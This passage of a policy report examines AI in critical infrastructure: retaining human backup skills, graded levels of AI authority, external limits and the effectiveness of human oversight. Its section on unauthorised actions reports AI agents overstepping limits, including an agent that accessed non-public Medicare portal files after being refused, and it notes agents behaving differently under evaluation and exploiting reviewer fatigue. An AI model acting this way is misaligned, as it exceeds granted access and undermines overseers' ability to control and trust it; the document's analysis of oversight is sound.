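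RAND also cites a nuclear-weapons component that scientists could not at first remake. This is almost certainly Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 warhead. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed more of it in 2000 to refurbish the warheads. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, almost all the experts had left, and only a small pilot plant remained. NNSA planned to build a new plant and allowed two years to relearn the process, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort did not fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the Fogbank problems cost $69 million. NNSA later said it had been making the material successfully since spring 2008, about eight years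 after the project began.

Sources disagree about how much of those eight years to blame on lost skill. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied forgetting the recipe but conceded that retirements had complicated the work. But according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the journal of Los Alamos, the laboratory responsible for the warhead's nuclear design, said that virtually all the institutional knowledge had gone. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read GAO's report as evidence of terrible management, and NNSA did manage the work badly. It let work at the pilot plant lapse for lack of money. In 2000, it also dropped the idea of an easier alternative material because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. NNSA's own review of an earlier warhead programme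 warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

Because of the dispute, eight years is a poor estimate of how long people take to relearn a difficult process, but it is a fair estimate of how long an organisation can take to recover a capability. A grid company that counts only the time needed to train someone will underestimate its own recovery time, which also includes finding instructors, building a simulator, reconstructing missing records and satisfying the regulator. If it still has one good instructor, it could measure the training time now by training a newcomer.

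The $69 million included $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby for a year during the wait for Fogbank, partly so its technicians would keep their skills. NNSA evidently thought this cheaper than letting them go.

### What a reserve team is worth

Suppose a company can keep a reserve team that runs its service by hand when the AI is down. The team costs 6 million a year, and the chance of a serious AI outage is 2% a year. An outage would cause losses of 700 million without the team and 100 million with it.

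The team therefore prevents 600 million of losses in an outage. If the chance of an outage is 2% a year, the team saves an expected 12 million a year and costs 6 million. The company breaks even when the yearly chance of an outage is 6 million divided by 600 million, or 1%. The losses should include those of customers and the public, since the question is whether society as a whole is better off with the team.

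All of these inputs are uncertain, and fairly ordinary errors can reverse the answer.

| Assumption | Expected yearly saving | After paying for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 12 million | +6 million |
| Outage chance is 5% | 30 million | +24 million |
| Outage chance is 0.5% | 3 million | −3 million |
| Losses without the team are 350 million | 5 million | −1 million |
| Team is out of practice, so losses with it are 400 million | 6 million | 0 |
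| Team is out of practice and outage chance is 1% | 3 million | −3 million |

A team that is out of practice may not be worth its cost. Suppose the company cuts the team's exercises to save 1 million a year, and the team can then limit losses only to 500 million. The team now costs 5 million and saves 4 million, so a small cut has turned a good investment into a bad one. Until an outage happened, the company's accounts would show only the 1 million saved.

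The chance of an outage is the hardest number to estimate. A company whose true risk is 2% a year has an 82% chance of going ten years without an outage, compared with 95% if its true risk is 0.5%. A decade without an outage is therefore weak evidence about whether the team is worth having.

The 2% should also include times when people choose to turn the AI off. With a reserve team on call, the supervisor in the invented control room could have switched off the suspect system and investigated. A company that counts only breakdowns will undervalue its reserve team, because the team also gives the company control over the AI while it is running.

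An expected value also treats a 2% chance each year of losing 700 million the same as a yearly bill of 14 million. A large insurer might accept that, but a town that could lose its heating in January might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk, particularly if people could die.

### The objection that reliable AI needs no backup

If the chance of an outage were 0.1% a year, the team would cost 6 million a year and save an average of 0.6 million. By this calculation, a sufficiently reliable AI would make the team a waste of money. As Bainbridge noted, some failures unfold within seconds, and human backup is also useless against those at any price.

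It is hard to show that an AI is that reliable. The company would need about 300 years of operation without a serious outage to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one is below 1%. A vendor with 100 customers could accumulate 300 years of operation in three years, but these would count as 300 years of evidence only if failures at different sites were independent. If all 100 customers run the same model, one bad update could stop them together, so three years without an outage would be much weaker evidence.

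Most evidence of past performance also comes from ordinary conditions. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI designed for uncertainty that statistics can represent will struggle with cascading failures and crises outside its training assumptions. Their argument is about how such systems work, and a better system might cope with more. But the states with COBOL systems show that a system can work well for years and then fail when demand jumps.

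An AI can also become unavailable without malfunctioning. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI depends on the same power, water and telecommunications that it helps to run. After a wide blackout, the grid's AI might need electricity from the grid it is supposed to restart. Batteries and generators at the data centre would help until they ran out.

The backup for an AI system could be a second AI, though it would need a different vendor, different data centres and preferably a different design. For some tasks this will be the right choice. A second AI might, for example, balance a grid from second to second better than any human team. People are still useful as backups because they are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as software, but a single event can also disable many of them at once. A pandemic could leave half the control room staff too ill to work while the AI kept running.

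### Which skills people can let go

The opposite mistake is to keep every skill. RAND warns that each profession may be tempted to call itself indispensable, and every profession can describe a disaster that only its members could prevent. Keeping just one $6 million team for each of CISA's 3,319 sub-functions would cost the United States about $20 billion a year, and one team could hardly cover a sub-function for the whole country. CISA's list doesn't rank cable access below electricity. A profession that wants public money for its skills should have to name the intolerable outcome, say how soon it would happen and explain why no substitute would do. Someone outside both the profession and the AI's vendor should check the answers.

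Many skills would fail this test. People can stop drafting routine reports, preparing invoices and compiling ordinary statistics by hand if delays are tolerable and others can relearn the work from written instructions. A reserve team also doesn't need to match the last few per cent of the AI's performance. It has to keep hospitals and homes supplied with power, and it doesn't matter much if it burns more fuel than the AI would. Not everyone needs the remaining skills. A company with 200 operators might need 20 who can balance the grid by hand, spread across shifts, and across ages so that they don't all retire together, as long as every shift has someone who can tell when the AI is going wrong.

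Before letting a skill lapse, the company should check that nobody needs it to judge the AI's work or to train others to do so. It should also record how the work was done, including any tricks missing from the manual, since NNSA had trouble recovering those.

Sometimes it is best to replace the system that makes a rare skill necessary. States that moved their benefits systems off COBOL no longer needed COBOL programmers for them. But Pennsylvania began such a replacement in 2006, and by 2017 the project had failed at a cost of $350 million, WHYY reported. The state still needed people who understood the old system, so a company should keep the old skill until the new system has worked under real stress.

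## Choosing how much authority to give an AI system

The supervisor in the invented control room could only leave the AI running or turn it off. Her company had let the AI do everything by itself and built no way to take back just part of that authority. Most tasks allow several arrangements between these extremes, and a company can choose a different one for each task.

### Five levels of authority

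Suppose a power line will overload at about six this evening unless somebody acts. The usual remedy is redispatch, which means reducing the output of power stations on one side of the line and increasing it on the other. An AI could have any of five levels of authority over this task.

| Level | What the AI does | If the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Forecasts the overload | The line overloads |
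| Recommends | Also proposes which power stations to adjust | The line overloads |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the orders and sends them once she agrees | The line overloads |
| Acts unless vetoed | Sends the orders after ten minutes unless she stops it | The orders go out |
| Acts alone | Sends the orders and reports afterwards | The orders go out |

If another fault occupies the supervisor for the ten minutes she has to respond, an AI that needs her approval does not act, but one that she can only veto goes ahead without her review.

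Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a longer, ten-level scale in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the highest levels the computer does the whole job, and these levels differ mainly in whether people find out afterwards. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that one system can have different levels of automation for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A grid company could automate all of its forecasting and still have people choose the response. The three researchers also proposed judging a level first by its effect on the people involved, including any loss of skill, and then by how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors would do.

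Official rules tend to make coarser distinctions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lets government agencies oversee AI agents with a human "in the loop", who takes part in decisions, or "on the loop", who watches and can step in. "On the loop" could cover both a supervisor who has ten minutes to veto an order and a manager who reads about it the next morning. The rules do call for a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

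### What decides the level

The time available matters because, as Bainbridge noted, people cannot respond to a failure that unfolds within seconds. Requiring approval for such a task only guarantees a late response. Time also limits how well people can correct the AI itself. Participants at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

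How much authority an AI system has over an action should also depend on whether someone can undo it. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. Undoing an action may also not undo its effects. A grid company can restore a district's power within minutes, but that may be too late for someone there on a home ventilator.

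An AI should also have less authority where its errors could spread, as they can when many sites share one model. If 200 hospitals used a model with the same flaw, it could harm patients in all of them before anyone noticed a pattern.

The last consideration is how well people know the system's limits. An AI can be accurate enough to inform engineers but far too inaccurate to act by itself. Suppose an AI monitors 1,000 generators, one of which is developing a fault. If it detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy generators, it will produce about ten false alarms for each fault it detects. Engineers might still find it useful if they only have to inspect eleven machines. But if the AI could shut generators down by itself, about ten of every eleven shutdowns would be unnecessary.

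These considerations can conflict. A very fast task needs automatic action, but a person should decide when the AI's limits are poorly understood. When both conditions apply, neither the AI nor a person may be suitable, and the company should change the task. It could run its lines further below capacity to allow more time to respond to an overload, or use a simpler device that engineers can test thoroughly.

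Electricity companies already let protection relays act without human approval. When a relay detects a short circuit, it signals a breaker to disconnect the line. The whole process takes roughly a tenth of a second, which leaves no time for a person to approve it. Engineers can accept this because an ordinary relay applies a fixed rule to a few measurements and can do very little else. A wrong disconnection is often easy to reverse, although several at once could black out a region. The need for equally fast action would not by itself justify giving a language model the same authority.

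An overloaded line heats up gradually, so the company usually has some minutes to consider a redispatch order. It can reverse a bad order, wasting some fuel, if it notices the mistake before the order overloads another line. An AI could reasonably make small adjustments alone and need approval for large ones. On a winter night with three lines already out of service, the grid may be in a state that nobody has tested the AI on, so small adjustments should need approval too.

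A hospital normally has hours to decide whether to discharge a patient. It can readmit her if the decision was wrong, but perhaps not soon enough. Her record may also omit the most important fact, such as that the daughter who was going to look after her has gone abroad. An AI can summarise the record, point out a missing test result and recommend a date, but a clinician who has spoken to the patient should decide. Someone in the emergency department may need the bed while the hospital waits for that clinician. The AI can shorten the wait by preparing the paperwork and booking transport, without any authority over the decision.

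### What the security agencies advise

The most relevant official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published jointly in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems, because AI may be too unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They also tell operators to limit what AI does without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

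According to the agencies, companies typically use predictive models close to the machinery and language models in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies want operators to be able to disable the AI features in equipment they buy, and to set thresholds at which a plant goes back to its non-AI systems, but they don't say what those thresholds should be. International standards offer limited help because they mostly cover office computing. The agencies' advice is voluntary, unlike the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act.

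In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published a companion document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which covers agents based on language models in any computer system. It is stricter, telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. But the agencies observe that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defence. Following their advice literally would remove agents from much of that work. They also explain how to obtain human approval for high-impact actions, which would hardly be necessary if every organisation kept to low-risk tasks. It makes most sense to treat low-risk work as the starting point. A July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) supports this reading, advising organisations to begin with lower-risk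 uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges.

### Unauthorised actions in 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, after the portal had refused it some information. The agent was taking part in an internal test of its capabilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

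People responded much more slowly than the harm alone would suggest when an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered the breach nearly eight weeks later, on 11 August, and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The government's systems had not detected it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

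In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. He puts the true number at more than 80. His company has an interest in the subject, and the count doesn't include runs in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show how often agents act without authorisation.

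Even a few cases are enough to show that an instruction doesn't limit what an AI system can do. In some of Anthropic's incidents, the company had told its models that they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. In practice, the models had the authority to do whatever was technically possible on those machines.

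The Medicare case is harder to classify because the portal had technical barriers, but they failed. A limit outside the AI helps only if the AI can't get around it. Information Age describes the portal as dated, and a minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. The failure should concern infrastructure companies, since many of them also depend on old equipment.

All of these agents were being trained or tested by their developers, and a product that a utility buys for one task may well behave better. But US agencies advise developers to build controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published this advice in October in a set of voluntary practices for "super intelligence",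 the term that a September executive order told federal agencies to use for AI.

### Limits outside the AI

A grid company could place a simple controller between the AI and the power stations to reject any order that would overload a line. The AI should not be able to change this controller. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend constraints that agents cannot override. They also recommend preventing agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs that record their actions.

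An AI's network connections can also determine how much authority it has. CISA and its partners prefer plants to send data out to an AI without giving it a lasting connection back in. An AI with no connection to the controls can only inform or recommend, whatever its instructions are. If the company later wants the AI to act, someone has to install a connection, which makes the change hard to overlook.

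Narrow permissions limit the damage a connected AI can do. The May guidance describes a fictional agent that installs software updates and has permission to change almost any file. Someone asks it to install an update and clear the firewall logs, and it does both. If it had been allowed only to install approved updates, the second request would have failed. For redispatch, the company might let an AI adjust ten named power stations by up to 50 megawatts each until eight that evening, with no access to line switching. The company should also cap the combined change, because thirty small adjustments can do as much harm as one large one. People have to decide in advance which actions need approval, because an AI that could classify its own actions as minor would be deciding how much authority it had.

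A company can then expand this authority in stages. CISA and its partners advise testing on separate equipment, then on realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. The grid company could next let the AI recommend redispatch orders for a year while engineers made the decisions. If it made 3,000 recommendations without a serious mistake, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would be seriously wrong in similar conditions. The AI should get more authority only for those conditions, which may not include a major storm. The company should also keep checking the AI after each expansion, because the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

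### Withdrawing authority

People can give an AI authority without losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that they may delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Whether they keep these depends partly on how easily they can take authority back.

The company should write down in advance the conditions for returning the AI to approval mode. It might do so if the separate controller rejects two orders within an hour, if the forecasts are unusually inaccurate, or if the vendor installs an untested update. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. A written rule also protects the supervisor. Without one, she may hesitate to interrupt a system her managers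 are proud of, because she would have to defend her decision on the basis of a suspicion.

Withdrawing part of the AI's authority is usually less disruptive than turning it off. If the invented company had built line switching and balancing to work separately, the supervisor could have stopped the switching she distrusted and kept the balancing, which nobody on her shift could take over. That would have given her more effective control, provided her staff could switch lines themselves.

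Isolating one computer may not stop an AI agent, because the agent may have access to several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The company also has to revoke the agent's credentials, the digital keys that let it use other systems, and it can do that quickly only if it has a list of them. Restoring authority should be harder than removing it. For example, any shift supervisor might be able to reduce the AI's authority, but raising it again would require an explanation of the fault and approval from someone who isn't responsible for keeping the service running that night.

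### The cost of too little authority

Requiring human approval can make a service less safe. In November 2026, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* warned that attackers were using AI agents to break into US government and infrastructure systems faster and at greater scale. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Elastic sells defensive software, so it benefits from such findings, but if the figure is roughly right, an analyst who takes fifteen minutes to approve a response will often be too late. A utility could let an AI lock an account or disconnect an office laptop without human approval, since staff can reverse either within minutes. Disconnecting a water pump's controller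 is riskier because it could stop the water.

Requiring a reviewer to approve an AI system's action is worth the delay when *p* × *c* × *H* is greater than *D*. In this formula, *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* is the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, *H* is the harm a wrong action would do, and *D* is the loss from waiting, including any risk the delay creates.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 redispatch adjustments a year, of which 500 are large, and 1 in 1,000 is wrong. A wrong adjustment does 10,000 of harm if small and 20 million if large. Supervisors catch half of the errors in the adjustments they review, and waiting for their approval costs 200 per adjustment. Approval then prevents an average of 5 of harm for each small adjustment and 10,000 for each large one. If supervisors review every adjustment, the company gains about 3 million a year after paying for the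 delays. If they review only the large ones, it gains 4.9 million. Requiring approval for the small adjustments costs the company almost 2 million a year and prevents about 50,000 of harm.

The result depends heavily on how well the supervisors review. If they approved nearly everything and caught only 1 error in 100, requiring approval would prevent an average harm of 200 per large adjustment, exactly equal to the harm the delay causes.

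## Keeping human oversight effective

How useful a supervisor's approval is depends on how well they review the AI's orders, so the hypothetical grid company has to ask what makes a person good at this.

### What an overseer needs

To stop a bad order, a supervisor needs information about the AI and the grid, the competence to judge what she sees, enough time, the power to intervene, and a reason to do so. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions. An overseer must have causal power over the system or its effects, "epistemic access" (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention), and "fitting intentions" (wanting to reduce the risk).

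They leave out competence because it works through the other conditions, since a competent person is more likely to know what to do and manage to do it. They treat time similarly, because someone with three seconds to respond may not understand the warning or may not reach the button. It is still useful for a company to list competence and time separately, because the company can cut the training budget or the staffing of a shift while leaving every screen and switch in place.

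A measure that helps meet one condition for effective oversight can undermine another. Requiring supervisors to explain each override should encourage them to take care, but Sterz and colleagues warn that someone who expects to struggle with the explanation may let a bad output stand. A supervisor whose bonus depends on low fuel costs also has a reason to approve whatever the AI recommends. Watching a screen all night probably isn't satisfying work, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that overseers are more likely to have the right intentions if their job is satisfying.

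### How people miss errors

Automation bias can mislead even experts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

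Other experiments seem much more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which doctors lost accuracy after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6% of observations. That figure covers all cases, including those in which the AI was right and could hardly have misled anyone. A hospital deciding whether to buy the AI should care about harm across all cases, but to find out whether its doctors can oversee the AI, it needs to know how they do when the AI is wrong.

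People also stop looking closely when little goes wrong, as Bainbridge observed of operators watching a display. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Participants readily noticed when the agent's code failed visibly. When the code contained a defect that passed the available checks, they often missed it while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. Because people can feel confident while missing a problem, a control room can't rely on its supervisors to report that they have stopped paying attention.

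Oversight gets harder as the number of decisions grows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle computer files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. Some reports involved both. The collection contains only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often tired users cause harm.

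This is called approval fatigue, and it also makes approvals misleading as evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The grid company planned to let its AI act alone after a year of recommendations without a serious mistake. If engineers spent that year approving recommendations without checking them, they may have missed serious mistakes. Attackers could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

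According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems and found that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

### Does overseeing AI weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that human oversight of AI agents gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can examine them, so its overseer takes shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, assume that an agent will do what its plan says and that code which passes its tests is correct. The more overseers rely on such shortcuts, the less often they look for evidence or question an answer, and the worse they become at both.

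Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval, which could create a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will favour fluent, confident outputs that are easy to skim, and users will review those even less carefully. An agent that could predict which work its overseer won't inspect might also leave its failures in that work.

This is a position paper and reports no new experiment. The studies it reviews give good support for several of the steps, showing that people accept wrong suggestions, lose track of a system they only monitor, and tire of prompts. Its evidence of declining ability comes largely from people who used AI to do their own work, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues infer that overseeing agents causes the same decline, and they call the feedback loop "potential". To test this, researchers would have to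 follow reviewers for months and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work.

The inference seems plausible for shallow review, which gives no more practice than following a computer's advice did in Bainbridge's plants. It is less convincing for a supervisor who solves the problem herself and then compares her answer with the AI's, because she is practising the skill. So the decline may depend on how a company organises review, and much of the paper is about that. It proposes six groups of remedies:

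- friction, such as making reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's
- careful choice of which decisions go to a person
- monitoring of reviewers, including with planted errors
- training and regular work without AI
- breaks, rotation and shifts
- jobs in which the reviewer is qualified and gains nothing from approving

Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. They also consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while its plan is still unfolding. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt to agents.

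### The price of wrongful overrides

Reviewers also reject good recommendations. Suppose the grid company's AI makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. The supervisor catches 6 of those, but she also overrides 2% of the 9,990 correct ones, or about 200. Her review is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 33 times (200 divided by 6) as much harm as a wrongful override. Counting her salary and any delay would raise this threshold.

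The rule for approvals in the previous section therefore needs another term. Review is worthwhile when *p* × *c* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W* + *D*. As before, the left side is the harm that review prevents, and *D* is the loss from delay. *f* is the share of correct recommendations she overrides, and *W* is the loss from each wrongful override.

If a wrongful override wastes 5,000 of fuel, review saves money only if an error costs more than about 167,000. Review is therefore well worth it for large adjustments, where an error costs 20 million, but not for small ones, where an error costs 10,000. In a hospital, if rejecting a correct diagnosis harmed a patient as much as accepting a wrong one, a reviewer with this record would cause 200 harms while preventing 6.

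| Situation | Errors caught | Wrongful overrides | A missed error must cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 200 | 33 times a wrongful override |
| She catches only 3 errors | 3 | 200 | 67 times |
| She is more suspicious, catching 8 but overriding 4% of correct recommendations | 8 | 400 | 50 times |
| The AI makes 1 error instead of 10 | 0.6 on average | 200 | 333 times |
| She reviews only the 500 riskiest recommendations, which contain 5 of the errors | 3 | 10 | 3.3 times |

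As an AI improves, human review becomes harder to justify unless the remaining errors are very harmful. A supervisor who is more suspicious of the AI catches more errors but does worse overall than a less suspicious one, unless those errors are harmful enough. A company therefore can't judge supervisors only by how many errors they catch.

It can't judge her by how often she overrides the AI either. In the original example, only 6 of her 206 overrides are right. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) found that some official guidance treats a decision as effectively automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An inspector following that guidance might take her 206 overrides as a sign of good oversight.

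### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer has some of the best support. Green, who is sceptical of most human oversight, accepts that this approach can improve decisions made with algorithms. But bad advice can still mislead people. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25% before seeing the AI's advice. They then switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 but abandoning a right answer in 38. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more common, though it seemed to make them larger.

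A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), tested workflows in which the AI gave either a first or a second opinion on a diagnosis. Both workflows did better than conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. Having people judge before they see the AI's opinion also takes time, and Sterz and colleagues note that people accept such systems less readily. For a grid company, the greatest advantage of judging first may be that supervisors keep practising.

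Planted errors are meant to keep reviewers alert when real errors are too rare to do so. Almost no bag at an airport contains a weapon, so some scanners insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in AI outputs in the same way, and giving a reviewer who misses them a break, different work or more training. They offer no trial showing that this keeps reviewers of AI agents alert. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it", but the effect could wear off after a run of good outputs.

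The case for using planted errors as a measurement is stronger. A supervisor who catches 6 of 10 real errors might have a true catch rate between about 26% and 88%. If she catches 60 of 100 planted ones, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or she will learn to recognise the tests. The company must also ensure that no planted order can reach a power station. It must count her wrongful overrides in the same period too, in case the tests have only made her more suspicious.

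Rotating supervisors is sensible in principle, but there is little direct evidence for this use. Rotating every half hour would suit the limits of attention that Bainbridge described, but supervisors would then spend much of their time catching up on the state of the grid. Two people could share a shift and take turns monitoring the grid closely, so that neither loses track of it, although the company would have to pay both.

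The table suggests that fewer, more important approvals would help more than anything else. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which each request tires the reviewer, so that beyond some point more requests make the system less safe. This result comes from a simulation that assumes fatigue, so a company can't use it to find that point for its own staff.

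An experiment with real people gave a less encouraging result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved every action individually. Another group set standing rules for each type of action: allow, ask or never. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower. People mostly chose "ask" and then approved the actions when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through under the rules, people had approved 133.

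The study's totals imply that even people who had to approve each action individually let through roughly 40% of the unrequested ones. Trained operators might do better in their own field. Still, reducing the number of prompts is not enough if people approve the ones that remain. The company has to choose which decisions the supervisor reviews based on risk, give her time for each, and prohibit outright the actions that nobody should approve. The selection method also has to be good, because in the example half of the errors are among the 9,500 recommendations she never sees.

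Reviewers need information that is independent of the AI, because if they see only the AI's account, they can do little more than check that it is consistent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a lack of independent information contributed to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. The automatic system had that information, but the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

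An AI's explanation of its recommendation isn't independent information. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. More recent evidence is mixed, and some experiments have found that people benefit more from AI when it explains itself. A grid supervisor would learn more from a line-temperature sensor that doesn't report through the AI, or from a simple calculation of the load the order would produce.

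### The case against routine human review

If an AI does a job better than its reviewer, the reviewer may make the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. They did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

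In one task, for example, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI's help. In a bird identification task, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This is a problem for infrastructure, where companies will often install an AI because it outperforms their staff, who may then be poor judges of when to trust it.

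The pattern also holds for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some details may be wrong, but the overall result is more credible because it agrees with the earlier, conventional review. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this comparison was exploratory and doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

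These averages don't settle whether a grid needs reviewers. An accuracy score counts an error that blacks out a city the same as one that wastes some fuel. A supervisor who lowers average accuracy can still be worth having if she stops a few disasters, as the calculation above shows. The researchers also chose the tasks in these experiments and could check afterwards whether the person or the AI had done better. On a night with three lines out of service, the company doesn't know whether its AI is still better than the reviewer. But she can only help if she notices that the AI has gone wrong, and the radiologists and programmers often didn't notice.

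Green examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that most of the evidence suggests people can't provide the protection these policies promise. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended release, which increased detention. He argues that such policies make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame from the officials who bought them to the staff who use them.

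Green's evidence comes mostly from courts, policing and welfare, where reviewers may never learn whether they were right. Grid operators often find out within minutes, which should help them learn when to distrust a system, provided it makes enough mistakes to learn from. Green also mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He doesn't want algorithms to run alone. He would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then to submit its case to public review.

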